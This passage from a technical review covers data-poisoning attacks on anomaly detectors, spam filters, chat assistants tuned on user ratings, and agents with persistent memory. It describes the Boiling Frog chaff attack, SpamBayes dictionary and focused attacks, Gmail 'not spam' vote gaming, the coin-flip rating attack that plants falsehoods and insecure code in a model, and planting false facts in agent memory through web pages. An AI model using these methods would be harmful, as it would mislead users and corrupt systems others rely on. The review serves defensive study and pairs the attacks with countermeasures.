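The result rests on several strong assumptions. Two favour the attacker, who knows the detector's exact state and supplies every new point during the attack. A real attacker would have to compete with legitimate traffic. The most important assumption, that the detector never discards old data, favours the defender, because the attacker's effort grows exponentially only as a result of the growing weight of past points. That weight also stops the detector from following legitimate changes in traffic, as Nelson acknowledges. Few operators would want such a detector, since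 the reason for retraining was to follow those changes.

### Detectors that discard old data

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, asked what happens when the detector keeps only a fixed number of points, $n$. Their detector is the same sphere, except that it updates after every accepted point. Each new point $x_i$ replaces an old one, and the centre $c_i$ moves accordingly:

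$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}\left(x_i - x_{\text{old}}\right).$$

For a detector that keeps everything, they confirmed the earlier result. After $i$ attack points the displacement is at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$, where $n$ is now the number of initial points, and this rearranges to the bound of $n(e^D - 1)$ points. For a detector with a fixed window, the simplest rule is to remove one point's worth of data at the current mean. The displacement is then

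$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

Every attack point moves the centre by the same $1/n$ of a radius because the total weight never grows. With a window of 1,000 points, an attacker needs 2,000 points instead of 6,389 to reach a target two radii away, and 5,000 instead of about 147,000 to reach one five radii away. Kloft and Laskov concluded that such a detector "cannot be considered secure" against an attacker who controls all the new data.

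Which old point the detector removes makes surprisingly little difference. Removing a random one gives the same displacement on average, and removing the oldest one is no safer. In simulations of 500 attack points against a window of 100, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, the centre still moved at a steady rate when the detector removed the old point nearest to the new one. This rule had seemed promising because it should keep the training set diverse and stop a cluster of attack points from taking over, but in high dimensions the centre moved even faster than under the simplest rule.

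### When most of the traffic is honest

The picture changes again when honest traffic keeps arriving during the attack. Suppose that a fraction $\nu$ of the new points comes from the attacker and the rest is honest traffic whose mean is still at the original centre. An attack point pushes the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius. An honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average, so the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. The two forces balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, and the expected displacement therefore never exceeds

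$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, one with 20% by 0.25 radii, and one with half the traffic by a full radius. Once the centre is close to its limit, further rounds barely move it. This limit protects a detector with a fixed window better than the exponential bound protects one that keeps all its data, because a sufficiently determined attacker can eventually put in the exponential effort.

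This limit assumes that the detector continues to accept all honest points. In reality, as the sphere moves, honest points on the far side start to fall outside it. The detector then excludes them from its training data, which weakens the pull back towards the original centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard. If the share of honest traffic that the detector rejects rises above a threshold $\alpha$, the operator stops the updates or restores a safe earlier version. With the safeguard in place, and assuming that honest traffic is symmetric along the direction of attack, the limit becomes

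$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5\%$ and $\nu = 5\%$ this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 of the simpler formula.

To test these limits in practice, they recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and generated attacks from 20 real exploits. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. All 20 exploits lay close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere. According to the theory, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic to get them accepted. Simulated attacks matched these predictions well. For the most distant exploit, with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

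Keeping all the old data, which produces the exponential bound, gives almost no extra protection against the exploits in this experiment. To reach a target 0.18 radii away, an attacker with full control needs about 197 points against a detector that began with 1,000 points and keeps everything, and 180 points against one with a fixed window of 1,000. Keeping the old data helps a great deal when the target is two radii away, but a sphere that has moved that far barely touches its old position and would reject almost all honest traffic. An operator would probably notice long before the attack was complete.

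The share of traffic the attacker must supply is a more useful obstacle, though how useful depends on how busy the site is. Sustaining 15% of all requests takes a lot of traffic on a busy public website, but may take only a few hundred requests a day on a quiet internal server.

### The Boiling Frog attack

The sphere is a deliberately simple model. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a more realistic detector in *Antidote* (2009), and Nelson's dissertation describes the experiments in detail. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed the detector in 2004. It looks for unusual surges of traffic in a backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between cities. Such a surge may be a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle.

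The detector measures the traffic on every link at regular intervals. Because a small number of large flows accounts for most of the traffic, the measurements tend to rise and fall together in a few typical patterns. Principal component analysis (PCA) identifies these patterns by finding the directions in which the data vary most. On Abilene, an American research network with 54 link measurements, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector splits each new measurement into a part that lies along these directions and a remainder, called the residual. It raises an alarm if the residual is too large. A sudden flood between two cities does not fit the usual patterns, so it normally leaves a large residual.

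To make a future flood fit the patterns PCA learns, the attacker sends junk traffic, or "chaff", along the route the flood will take. He has to vary the amount, because PCA's main directions are those in which the traffic varies most. In the most practical version, he monitors the link where he injects the chaff and adds most when traffic there is already heavy. This tilts PCA's main directions towards the route. When the flood comes, much of it counts as ordinary variation, and the residual stays below the threshold.

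In a first set of experiments, the researchers poisoned one week of recorded Abilene traffic, trained the detector on it, and simulated floods in the following week. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When the chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38%, but nobody could have that knowledge in practice.

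A sudden 10% increase might attract attention, so the group also tried a slower version. Here the detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything it flagged. The attacker begins with a little chaff and adds more each week, so that each new detector gets used to slightly more of it than the last. The researchers named this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will not jump out of water that heats up slowly enough. They tried four schedules, in which traffic on the affected links grew by a factor of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 or 1.15 per week:

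- At 15% growth per week, the detector missed more than 70% of floods after three weeks.
- At 5%, it missed half of them after three weeks.
- At 2%, it took longer, but by the tenth week the detector was missing more than half.

The detector removed only about 5% of the chaff under the three slower schedules. It removed much more under the fastest schedule at first, but after about a month that share had also fallen to about 5%, because the detector had learned to treat heavy chaff as normal.

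These results come from simulated traffic with stable daily and weekly patterns. The real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack. Nelson argues that stable traffic is the ideal case for PCA, so an attack that works there should be a concern elsewhere too. That is plausible, but the experiments don't show how fast the attack would work on a real network.

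The slow attack may also save less traffic than it seems to. In the single-week experiments, the attacker had to increase traffic by about 18% to get half of the floods past the detector. Growth of 5% per week compounds to nearly as much over three weeks, about 16%, though the two figures come from different data. The main benefit to the attacker is that no single week looks very different from the one before.

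Unlike the sphere, this detector is retrained from scratch each week on a single week of traffic. The previous model affects the new one only by filtering that traffic, but this was enough for the attack to build up. Training only on recent data therefore does not isolate one round of training from the next if the previous model selects the data.

### The Antidote defence

Rubinstein and colleagues also developed a defence, which they called Antidote. It relies on robust statistics, a branch of statistics that studies methods on which a minority of extreme values has little effect. Ordinary PCA measures variation by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring gives extreme values a lot of weight, and the chaff exploits this. Antidote instead uses the median absolute deviation,

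$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}_i \left| r_i - \text{median}_j\, r_j \right|,$$

where the $r_i$ are the data projected onto a candidate direction. To make this quantity arbitrarily large, an attacker would have to control half of the data. Antidote then looks for the directions with the largest MAD, using an approximate search method by Croux and colleagues. It also sets the alarm threshold in a more robust way, because the usual formula fitted the new residuals badly.

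At any given level of chaff in the single-week experiments, floods got past the Antidote defence about half as often as they got past ordinary PCA. Without chaff, Antidote was only slightly worse than PCA at telling floods from normal traffic.

The difference was larger against the Boiling Frog attack. After ten weeks of 2% growth, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of floods, while PCA missed more than half. The two fastest schedules became less effective against Antidote after a few weeks because, as the chaff grew, Antidote flagged more of it as abnormal and kept it out of the next training set. With ordinary PCA, each poisoned model made the next round of poisoning easier.

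These tests probably overstate the defence's strength somewhat, because the researchers had designed the chaff to mislead ordinary PCA. The strategy that used full knowledge of the network was the most effective against PCA but the least effective against Antidote. Adding a constant amount of chaff at random times still had some effect on Antidote. An attacker who knew about Antidote would presumably plan differently. Nelson lists the worst possible attack on Antidote as an open question.

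### How the two schemes classify these attacks

The attacks on both detectors are clearly causative on the influence axis, and the Berkeley group classified them that way. The original sphere would have flagged the exploit, and a detector trained on clean data would have flagged most of the floods. They get through because the attacker has changed what the detector learned. The final exploit or flood is an ordinary input to a finished model, but in the causative game the attacker may also shape the evaluation data.

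The stage of these attacks is harder to classify, because the same packet can fit NIST's definitions of both deployment time and training time. Every attack point reaches a detector that is already in service, and every point the detector accepts also becomes training data. One could call each retraining a new training stage, but then "training-time" would mean the same as "causative" and would no longer indicate whether the system was in use.

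Like other later authors, Kloft and Laskov define the two kinds of attack by the stage at which they occur, and they class their own attack as causative. Yet in their experiments on web traffic, the attack starts only after the detector has gone online. Their classification makes sense if "training" means a process that continues during use, but they do not comment on this ambiguity.

The causative label is less helpful for choosing a defence. It correctly suggests making the learner more robust, as Antidote does. It also suggests screening the training data, but this detector already does that, and the attacker sends only points that pass. Testing each point's effect would probably not help much either, because one point in a window of 1,000 moves the centre by at most a thousandth of the radius.

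Some of the useful defenses come from the exploratory side of the Berkeley group's division. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested detecting exploratory probing by watching for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary. The attack on the sphere is causative, but it also produces such a cluster, because the most effective attack points all lie on the sphere's edge. Limiting how much traffic one source can send would also help, and operators usually think of that as a measure for the deployed system. Dividing attacks by stage at least leads the defender to check live traffic, though that check alone isn't enough.

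The Berkeley group's test with known intrusions could also work, but only if the operator compares the current detector with a much older version, such as one from several months ago. A Boiling Frog attack changes the detector gradually, so each weekly change may look acceptable. The older version would show the accumulated drift, but the operator would then have to work out how much of it comes from legitimate changes in traffic.

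Neither label describes how long the damage lasts, which depends mainly on what training data the detector keeps. Suppose an attacker has moved the sphere by 0.18 radii and then stops, and the detector accepts the honest traffic that follows. With a fixed window of 1,000 points, about 690 honest points halve the displacement. A detector that began with 1,000 points and keeps everything needs about 1,200, and the attack points never leave its training set. The weekly PCA detector could recover after one clean week, as long as the poisoned model does not reject too much of the honest traffic.

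The labels also don't record the number of retraining rounds, although it can change the effort an attacker needs more than anything else about the attack. Moving the sphere by two radii takes more than twice as many attack points over four rounds as over 52. Both versions are causative, and both fall at the same ambiguous point in the lifecycle. To estimate the risk, a defender needs to know how often the detector retrains, how much old data it keeps, and what share of the new data an attacker could supply.

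## Spam filters and chat assistants that learn from users

The traffic detectors selected their own training data, but spam filters and chat assistants rely more on their users for it. When a user marks a message as spam or gives an answer a thumbs-up, the system may later learn from that feedback. An attacker can therefore tamper with the inputs, the feedback or both.

### How SpamBayes learns

The formulas behind SpamBayes's token and message scores, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out in 2008, explain why a few messages can do so much damage. Let $q_S(w)$ be the fraction of the spam messages in the training set that contain the token $w$, and $q_H(w)$ the fraction of the ham messages that do. The raw score of the token is

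$$P(w) = \frac{q_S(w)}{q_S(w) + q_H(w)}.$$

If half of the training messages are spam, this is simply the fraction of the messages containing $w$ that are spam. The filter then pulls the score towards a default value $b$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,b + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the token, and $s$ sets how much evidence it takes to move the score away from the default.

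To classify a new message, the filter takes up to 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent pieces of statistical evidence. For $n$ tokens,

$$H = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \log f(w)\Big), \qquad I = \frac{1+H-S}{2}.$$

Here $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, and $S$ is $H$ with $1-f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. $H$ approaches 1 when the tokens indicate spam, and $S$ approaches 1 when they indicate ham. By default, the filter labels a message ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

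Adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who wants legitimate mail to look like spam should therefore put as many words as possible into messages that the filter will train on as spam.

An attacker can change the scores of rare words most easily. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and "escrow" appears in ten of the ham messages and none of the spam, so its raw score is 0. If the filter then learns 101 attack messages containing the word as spam, the score rises to 0.91. The same attack on a common word that appears in 2,000 ham messages and 500 spam messages raises its score only from 0.20 to 0.23. Huang and colleagues point out that the next message will probably contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely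 to appear.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Nelson and colleagues used this weakness to build two versions of the rogue filter, the causative availability attack described earlier. One of them, the dictionary attack, is indiscriminate and uses messages that contain a whole dictionary. Once the filter has learned these messages as spam, it puts so much legitimate mail in the spam folder that users switch it off and see the spammer's advertisements again.

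The researchers used the TREC 2005 corpus, which contains 92,189 messages based on emails from the energy company Enron, with added spam. They trained the filter on 10,000 of these, half of them spam, and added attack messages made from different word lists. A list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, did more damage than the 98,568 words of a standard spelling dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

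That 1% is a little misleading, because the attack messages are very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set. A limit on message length would presumably stop the simplest version of the attack, though an attacker could spread the word list over more messages.

The focused attack is targeted at a particular message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid can send the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. Once the filter has learned to associate these words with spam, it is likely to block the bid. The contractor doesn't need to know the bid's exact text. In a test with a 5,000-message inbox and 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases.

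The published figures for smaller focused attacks conflict. Nelson and colleagues report that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time with 100 attack messages, a 5,000-message inbox and an attacker who guesses half of the words. Barreno, in his dissertation of the same year, reports nearly 100% for the same conditions. Later results from the group are closer to the higher figure.

### Reject On Negative Impact

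The group's main defence was the test-training method mentioned earlier, which they named Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. In the version that Barreno and colleagues tested in 2010, it works as follows:

1. From mail it already has, the defender draws a training set of 100 messages and a quiz set of another 100 with known labels.
2. The defender trains one filter on the training set, and a second on the same set plus the candidate message.
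3. Both filters classify the quiz set, and the defender records how many more mistakes the second one makes.
4. After repeating this with three pairs of sets, the defender rejects the candidate if the average loss of accuracy is much larger than ordinary messages cause. The cutoff is three standard deviations below the median.

RONI rejected every dictionary message but missed most of the focused ones. The table shows the share of legitimate mail that the filter still labelled as ham when attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages. The share is of all legitimate mail for the dictionary attacks, and of target messages only for the focused attacks.

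| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, every possible token | 4.6% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, spelling dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 30% of words guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% of words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

A dictionary message damages the scores of words that appear throughout the quiz set, so its effect is visible there. A focused message is harder to detect because it damages the scores of words in one future email, which may have little in common with anything in the quiz set. Even when the attacker guessed every word of the target email, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages.

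The defence also wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, and an unoptimised version made training about a hundred times slower. It may reject a new kind of spam that a user has labelled correctly, because that spam looks unlike earlier spam. The filter would then be slow to adapt, which is the problem retraining was supposed to solve.

Both attacks are causative, so they fall in the same class on the influence axis, but RONI only works against one of them. The Berkeley group's specificity axis is the better guide here, because a defence that measures average accuracy is likely to catch attacks that lower it and to miss those that change the answer to a single question.

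### How the retraining policy changes the class

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can somehow get messages into the training set, which they called the contamination assumption. Whether this is true depends on how the filter retrains. The next table shows how four retraining policies treat two emails, a disguised advertisement that got past the filter and a dictionary message that the filter caught.

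| Retraining policy | Disguised advertisement in the inbox | Dictionary message in the spam folder |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrains | No effect on the learner | No effect on the learner |
| All mail, with the filter's own labels | The filter learns it as ham, and similar spam passes more easily | The filter learns it as spam, and ordinary words get worse scores |
| All mail, with correct labels from people | The filter learns it as spam and improves | The filter learns it as spam, and ordinary words get worse scores |
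| Only mistakes that users report | The filter learns it as spam if somebody reports it | No effect, because the filter made no mistake |

The advertisement from the introduction is an evasion that also becomes causative under the second policy if it lets later spam through. The dictionary message is causative under the two middle policies. Under the last policy, the attacker would have to write messages that contain the dictionary and still get past the current filter. Nelson and colleagues thought this might be possible.

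The defender's policy therefore determines the class of the attack, and changing the policy can turn a harmless email into a causative attack even if attackers keep sending the same emails.

### Intention, capability and effect

If the same email can belong to different attack classes, an analyst has to decide whether the class describes what the sender meant to do, what the sender could do, or what happened to the learner.

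The Berkeley papers explain influence by the attacker's capability. As noted earlier, this would class ordinary spammers as causative attackers, but capability is the right thing to ask about before an attack. For example, *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risks to machine-learning systems, includes questions that the operator of a system that scores customer reviews can answer without having seen an attack: how often the operator retrains the model on new reviews, how it screens them, and what an attacker could observe of the results.

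An attacker's intention is a poor guide to what the learner will do, although classifying by intention fits the everyday meaning of "attack". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user got a chat assistant to break its restrictions and then gave it positive feedback. The user may just have been pleased, but if the developer trains on that feedback, the model learns to repeat the behaviour, as it would if the user had intended sabotage.

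The remaining criterion is effect. The test in the introduction uses it, because it compares the learner with the one that would exist without the attacker's data. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of data poisoning, because Tay began posting offensive tweets after interacting with trolls and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Judged by effect, this was poisoning only to the extent that Tay had learned from the trolls. If Tay just repeated what they told it to say, they exploited it without changing it.

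Classifying by effect is awkward for failed attacks. A dictionary message that RONI rejects leaves the learner unchanged, so it isn't causative, and it doesn't exploit any existing mistake either. It is most naturally described as an attempted causative attack, but that description depends on the attacker's intention. Intention also matters when a provider decides whether to suspend an account. For attacks that succeed, though, effect is the best of the three criteria, provided that the defender can wait to see it or predict it from the retraining policy.

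### False votes on Gmail

In the SpamBayes experiments, the filter always learned the attack messages as spam. Nelson and colleagues noted that attacks would be more powerful if the attacker could get messages learned as ham. Huang and colleagues thought this unrealistic for a small organisation, whose members have no reason to sabotage their own filter and are hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate. But they added in a footnote that many webmail users may be malicious and may mislabel messages deliberately.

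Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) reported in *Spam or ham?* that spammers controlled large collections of hijacked webmail accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The paper calls this a vote gaming attack. It lets a spammer's servers send for longer before the provider blocks them.

Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts to shift the filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not give a figure for how far they moved it.

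In these attacks, catching a spam message is not enough to protect the filter, because the message lands in the spam folder of an account the spammer controls, where he can mark it as legitimate. The third policy in the table, which looked the safest against disguised spam, also fails when attackers supply the labels.

Users can also lie in the opposite direction and report good content as bad. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization. In 2017, for example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the rankings. He advises checking whether reports are authentic and combining them with other evidence, rather than letting them trigger a penalty directly.

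He recommends three measures against false "not spam" votes. The provider can limit how many training examples any one user or address contributes. It can run each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for large differences. It can also keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must label correctly before release.

### Rating attacks on chat assistants

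Developers of chat assistants commonly use preference tuning, which makes a language model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. Some of these ratings come from ordinary users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one such user could change what the model tells everyone else.

Their attacker can write prompts and rate answers, but cannot write the answers. He can only reward something that the model has produced itself, so he first has to get it to produce the falsehood. In their main example, he wants the model to believe in a fictional animal called a wag:

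1. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin. If it comes up heads, the model should reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle. If tails, it should reply that no such species is known. In the stronger version he adds the question "What is a Wag?" at the end.
2. He gives a thumbs-up when the model asserts the falsehood and a thumbs-down when it gives the true answer.
3. He repeats this many times, with some variation in the wording.
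4. The provider later trains the model on these ratings together with everyone else's.
5. Other users who ask about wags, without any mention of a coin, may now get the false answer.

Most of the experiments used a method called KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It minimizes the average of

$$1 - \sigma\big(v\beta\,[r(x,y) - z_0(x)]\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

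Here $v$ is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The quantity $r$ measures how much more likely the tuned model $\pi_\theta$ is than the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $z_0$ measures how far the tuned model has moved from the original overall. Training therefore makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

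The coin flip makes each rating count for more. A simplified model with only two possible answers shows why. Let the model give the false answer with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the strength of its preference for that answer. Approving the false answer raises $\theta$ in proportion to $1-p$, and the attacker gets the chance to do so with probability $p$. Disapproving the true answer raises $\theta$ in proportion to $p$, and that chance comes with probability $1-p$. The expected push per rating is therefore proportional to

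$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

The push is zero if the model never or always gives the false answer, and largest at $p = 1/2$. Real models came fairly close to an even split. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47%. Zephyr-7B, the small open model used for the main results, gave it 68% of the time, which in this simplified model still produces 87% of the maximum push.

The main training sets had 2,000 ratings, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a standard public collection. Given a true and a false statement about a fictional entity, Zephyr picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 65% after the stronger version. For false financial news, such as a claim that the S&P 500 had fallen by 9%, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The researchers also trained the model to write code that skips a security check when connecting to a website, and it did so in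 60% of open-ended coding answers. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments.

Honest ratings did little to dilute the attack. With only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. In the anomaly detector, by contrast, each honest point pulled the centre back, so the attacker's share of the traffic set a limit on the damage. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings have little effect because they concern unrelated subjects. A thumbs-up for a recipe does not contradict a claim about wags, much as ordinary mail does little to protect a rare word's score in SpamBayes. For this kind of attack, the number of malicious ratings may matter more than their share.

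The attack is less effective when users ask open questions. At the usual size of attack, the model answered open questions about fictional animals and financial news from its original knowledge. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Apparently, an attacker can more easily make a model favor a bad behavior it has already learned, such as writing insecure code, than make it state a new fact without being prompted for it.

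The attack's effect also depended heavily on the tuning method. Under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, the effect was 11% on the multiple-choice test and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but the effect looks much smaller. They simulated the rating logs and tested small open models, so the experiments don't show whether the attack would get past a commercial provider's safeguards. A cap on ratings per account, like the one Bursztein recommends, would at least force the attacker to use many accounts.

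Work in 2026 has concentrated on a different attacker, who tampers with a finished collection of preferences. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks that reverse labels in a fixed dataset, so that the worse of two answers appears to be the preferred one, and notes that the attacker cannot add new comparisons. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human preferences, and "offline" means that the developer collected them beforehand.) The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* can write any prompt but does not alter anyone else's ratings. Both attacks are causative, but protecting the stored dataset against alteration would stop only the label reversal, and limiting ratings per account would mainly hinder the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*.

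Defences against deliberate label reversal are still at an early stage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) observes that most methods for making offline preference tuning robust deal with random errors, and few with an adversary who chooses which labels to reverse. It also cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds data to mislead offline RLHF may need a large poisoned set. The open-ended results for wags fit that finding better than the multiple-choice results do.

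### Learning from mistakes and from catches

An attacker can influence training without supplying a false label, because the system's own behaviour affects which labels it receives. Users correct the mistakes they notice. Huang and colleagues point out that people are likely to report spam in their inbox, but much less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. This makes the focused attack hard to recover from. If the filter blocks the competitor's bid, the customer probably never sees it and never corrects the label. A filter that retrains on its own labels will then learn to treat the bid as spam, and will be even more likely to block the next one.

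Missing reports can also corrupt the training data. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Google's email defences, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that users label only the filter's errors, so Google has to choose its examples of correctly classified mail from unlabelled messages. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training set as good mail, which benefits the spammer even though the users are honest.

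Sometimes an attacker wants the system to catch him. Barreno and colleagues describe the red herring attack, which Newsome, Karp and Song devised against Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer worms from captured examples. The attacker puts the same irrelevant feature into every early copy of the worm. Polygraph catches these copies and learns to treat the feature as a necessary part of the worm. The attacker then releases copies without it, and they get through. The first wave is the causative part of the attack, even though its immediate result is a series of failed intrusions.

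### The delay between a rating and its effect

The causative label helps someone investigate a false answer from a chat assistant. The victim's conversation contains only an ordinary question, so checking it for malicious prompts will find nothing. An investigator who knows the attack might be causative will look at earlier ratings, possibly from another user months before. Classifying the attack by stage is less helpful, because the attacker used the deployed assistant like any other customer but did the damage through training, so one could defend labeling it as either a deployment or a training attack.

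But "causative" covers both ratings that the provider has only stored and ratings that it has already trained on. Suppose an attacker rates 200 coin-flip answers on 1 March and the provider next tunes its model on 1 June. Until then the ratings sit in a database and the model answers everyone as before, so $s_t = \tilde{s}_t$ in the notation from the introduction. Before the update, the provider can remove the attack completely by deleting the ratings. Afterwards it has to restore an earlier model or train again, and also delete the ratings, since otherwise the model may learn the same falsehood in the next round of tuning.

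A false vote can take effect at two speeds. Taylor and colleagues describe how clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" fed both a running reputation for each sender and a separate system that learned rules for classifying mail. Reputations could change very quickly, while the rules would change only when the system was retrained. Correcting the sender's reputation would not remove the false vote from the training data.

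Updates are harder to undo in some learners than in others. SpamBayes computes its scores from counts, so an operator who finds a dictionary attack message can subtract it from the counts and recover the scores exactly, unless the poisoned filter has since mislabelled other training messages. A language model's weights mix the effects of all its training data, so an operator can't simply subtract the effect of one message.

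It is therefore better to catch the attack before the update, but a narrow attack is hard to detect then. Testing a new classifier on Bursztein's golden dataset would reveal whether it had become worse overall. The test would probably miss a model whose answers had changed only about wags, because it is unlikely to include the question that the attacker cares about. RONI missed the focused attack for the same reason.

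## Agents that write to a persistent memory

The chat assistants in the previous section learned only when their provider retrained the model. Many AI agents carry information between sessions more quickly by keeping notes. After a session, the agent's software saves whatever may be useful later, such as a user's preferences or the steps that solved a problem. When the next request arrives, the software adds some of these notes to the model's input. An attacker who gets text into the notes can affect the agent's behaviour long afterwards, which security researchers call memory poisoning. The model's weights stay fixed, so it is not obvious whether the attacker has changed the learner or only exploited it.

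### How an agent's memory works

When a language model answers, it can use only its weights and the text in front of it, called its context. The context is lost when the session ends, unless a memory system saves part of it. Yang and colleagues, whose MemoryDojo benchmark compares five memory systems, describe the process with two operators:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

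Here $x_t$ is the user's request in session $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the record of that session, including the agent's actions, tool outputs, and final response. The write operator $U$ is the memory's update rule, and the retrieval operator $\rho$ selects the stored text $c_t$ that the model reads along with the request.

In the notation from the introduction, the state at the start of session $t$ is $s_t = M_{t-1}$ and the new data are $d_t = \tau_t$. If $F$ stands for the model with its fixed weights, the output is

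$$o_t = g(x_t, s_t) = F\big(x_t, \rho(s_t, x_t)\big),$$

where $o_t$ covers everything the agent does in the session. An attacker may have no access to $M$ at all and still get text into $\tau_t$, because the record includes the web pages, emails and documents that the agent read.

The five systems in MemoryDojo differ in what they keep and in what they return:

| Memory system | What it stores after a session | What a later session receives |
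|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note on the session, with generated keywords and links to related notes | Up to five notes, including linked ones |
| Graphiti | The session text, plus a graph of people, things and relations extracted from it | Up to ten facts from the graph |
| Letta | Short "core" blocks, the conversation history and an archive | All the core blocks, plus up to five results from each of two searches |
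| Mem0 | Facts that a language model extracts from the session | Up to 20 facts |
| Memora | Extracted facts, search cues and the original episodes | Facts, often with the episodes they came from |

These differences affect what an attacker can achieve. In one banking test, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word, but the facts it later returned did not include it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent can come to write to its memory, only the first of which needs an explicit command. Somebody may tell the agent to remember something. The agent may have standing instructions to save anything relevant. Its context may fill up, so that it has to condense the conversation into a summary. It may also turn a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure, or "skill".

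### A false fact across two sessions

Suppose that on 3 March a user asks an agent to find a café for a team lunch. One café's web page has a menu and, further down, a false statement that the town library is closed on Thursdays. The agent recommends a café, and the lunch goes well. On 24 March the user asks the agent to plan a trip to return some library books, which are due that Thursday. The agent schedules the trip for Friday, and the user pays a late fee.

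1. The input is the sentence on the café's page, which reaches the agent as part of a tool result.
2. The write happens after the first session, when the memory system saves "The library is closed on Thursdays" as a fact about the town.
3. The read happens three weeks later. The new request mentions the library, so the retrieval operator returns the stored sentence.
4. The harm is the wrong plan and the late fee.

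The second session contains no web page from the attacker, and the café may have corrected its site by then. Under the test from the introduction, we compare this agent with one whose memory never received the sentence. The agent without the sentence would have looked up the opening hours or planned the trip for Thursday, so the harm depends on a change in the stored state.

Storing a claim can also make it look more reliable than it was. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment instruction in a supplier's document that is valid only until 30 June. If the memory system saves the account details without the date, the temporary instruction becomes a permanent rule. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim with more confidence than the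 user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

### How often poisoned memories take effect

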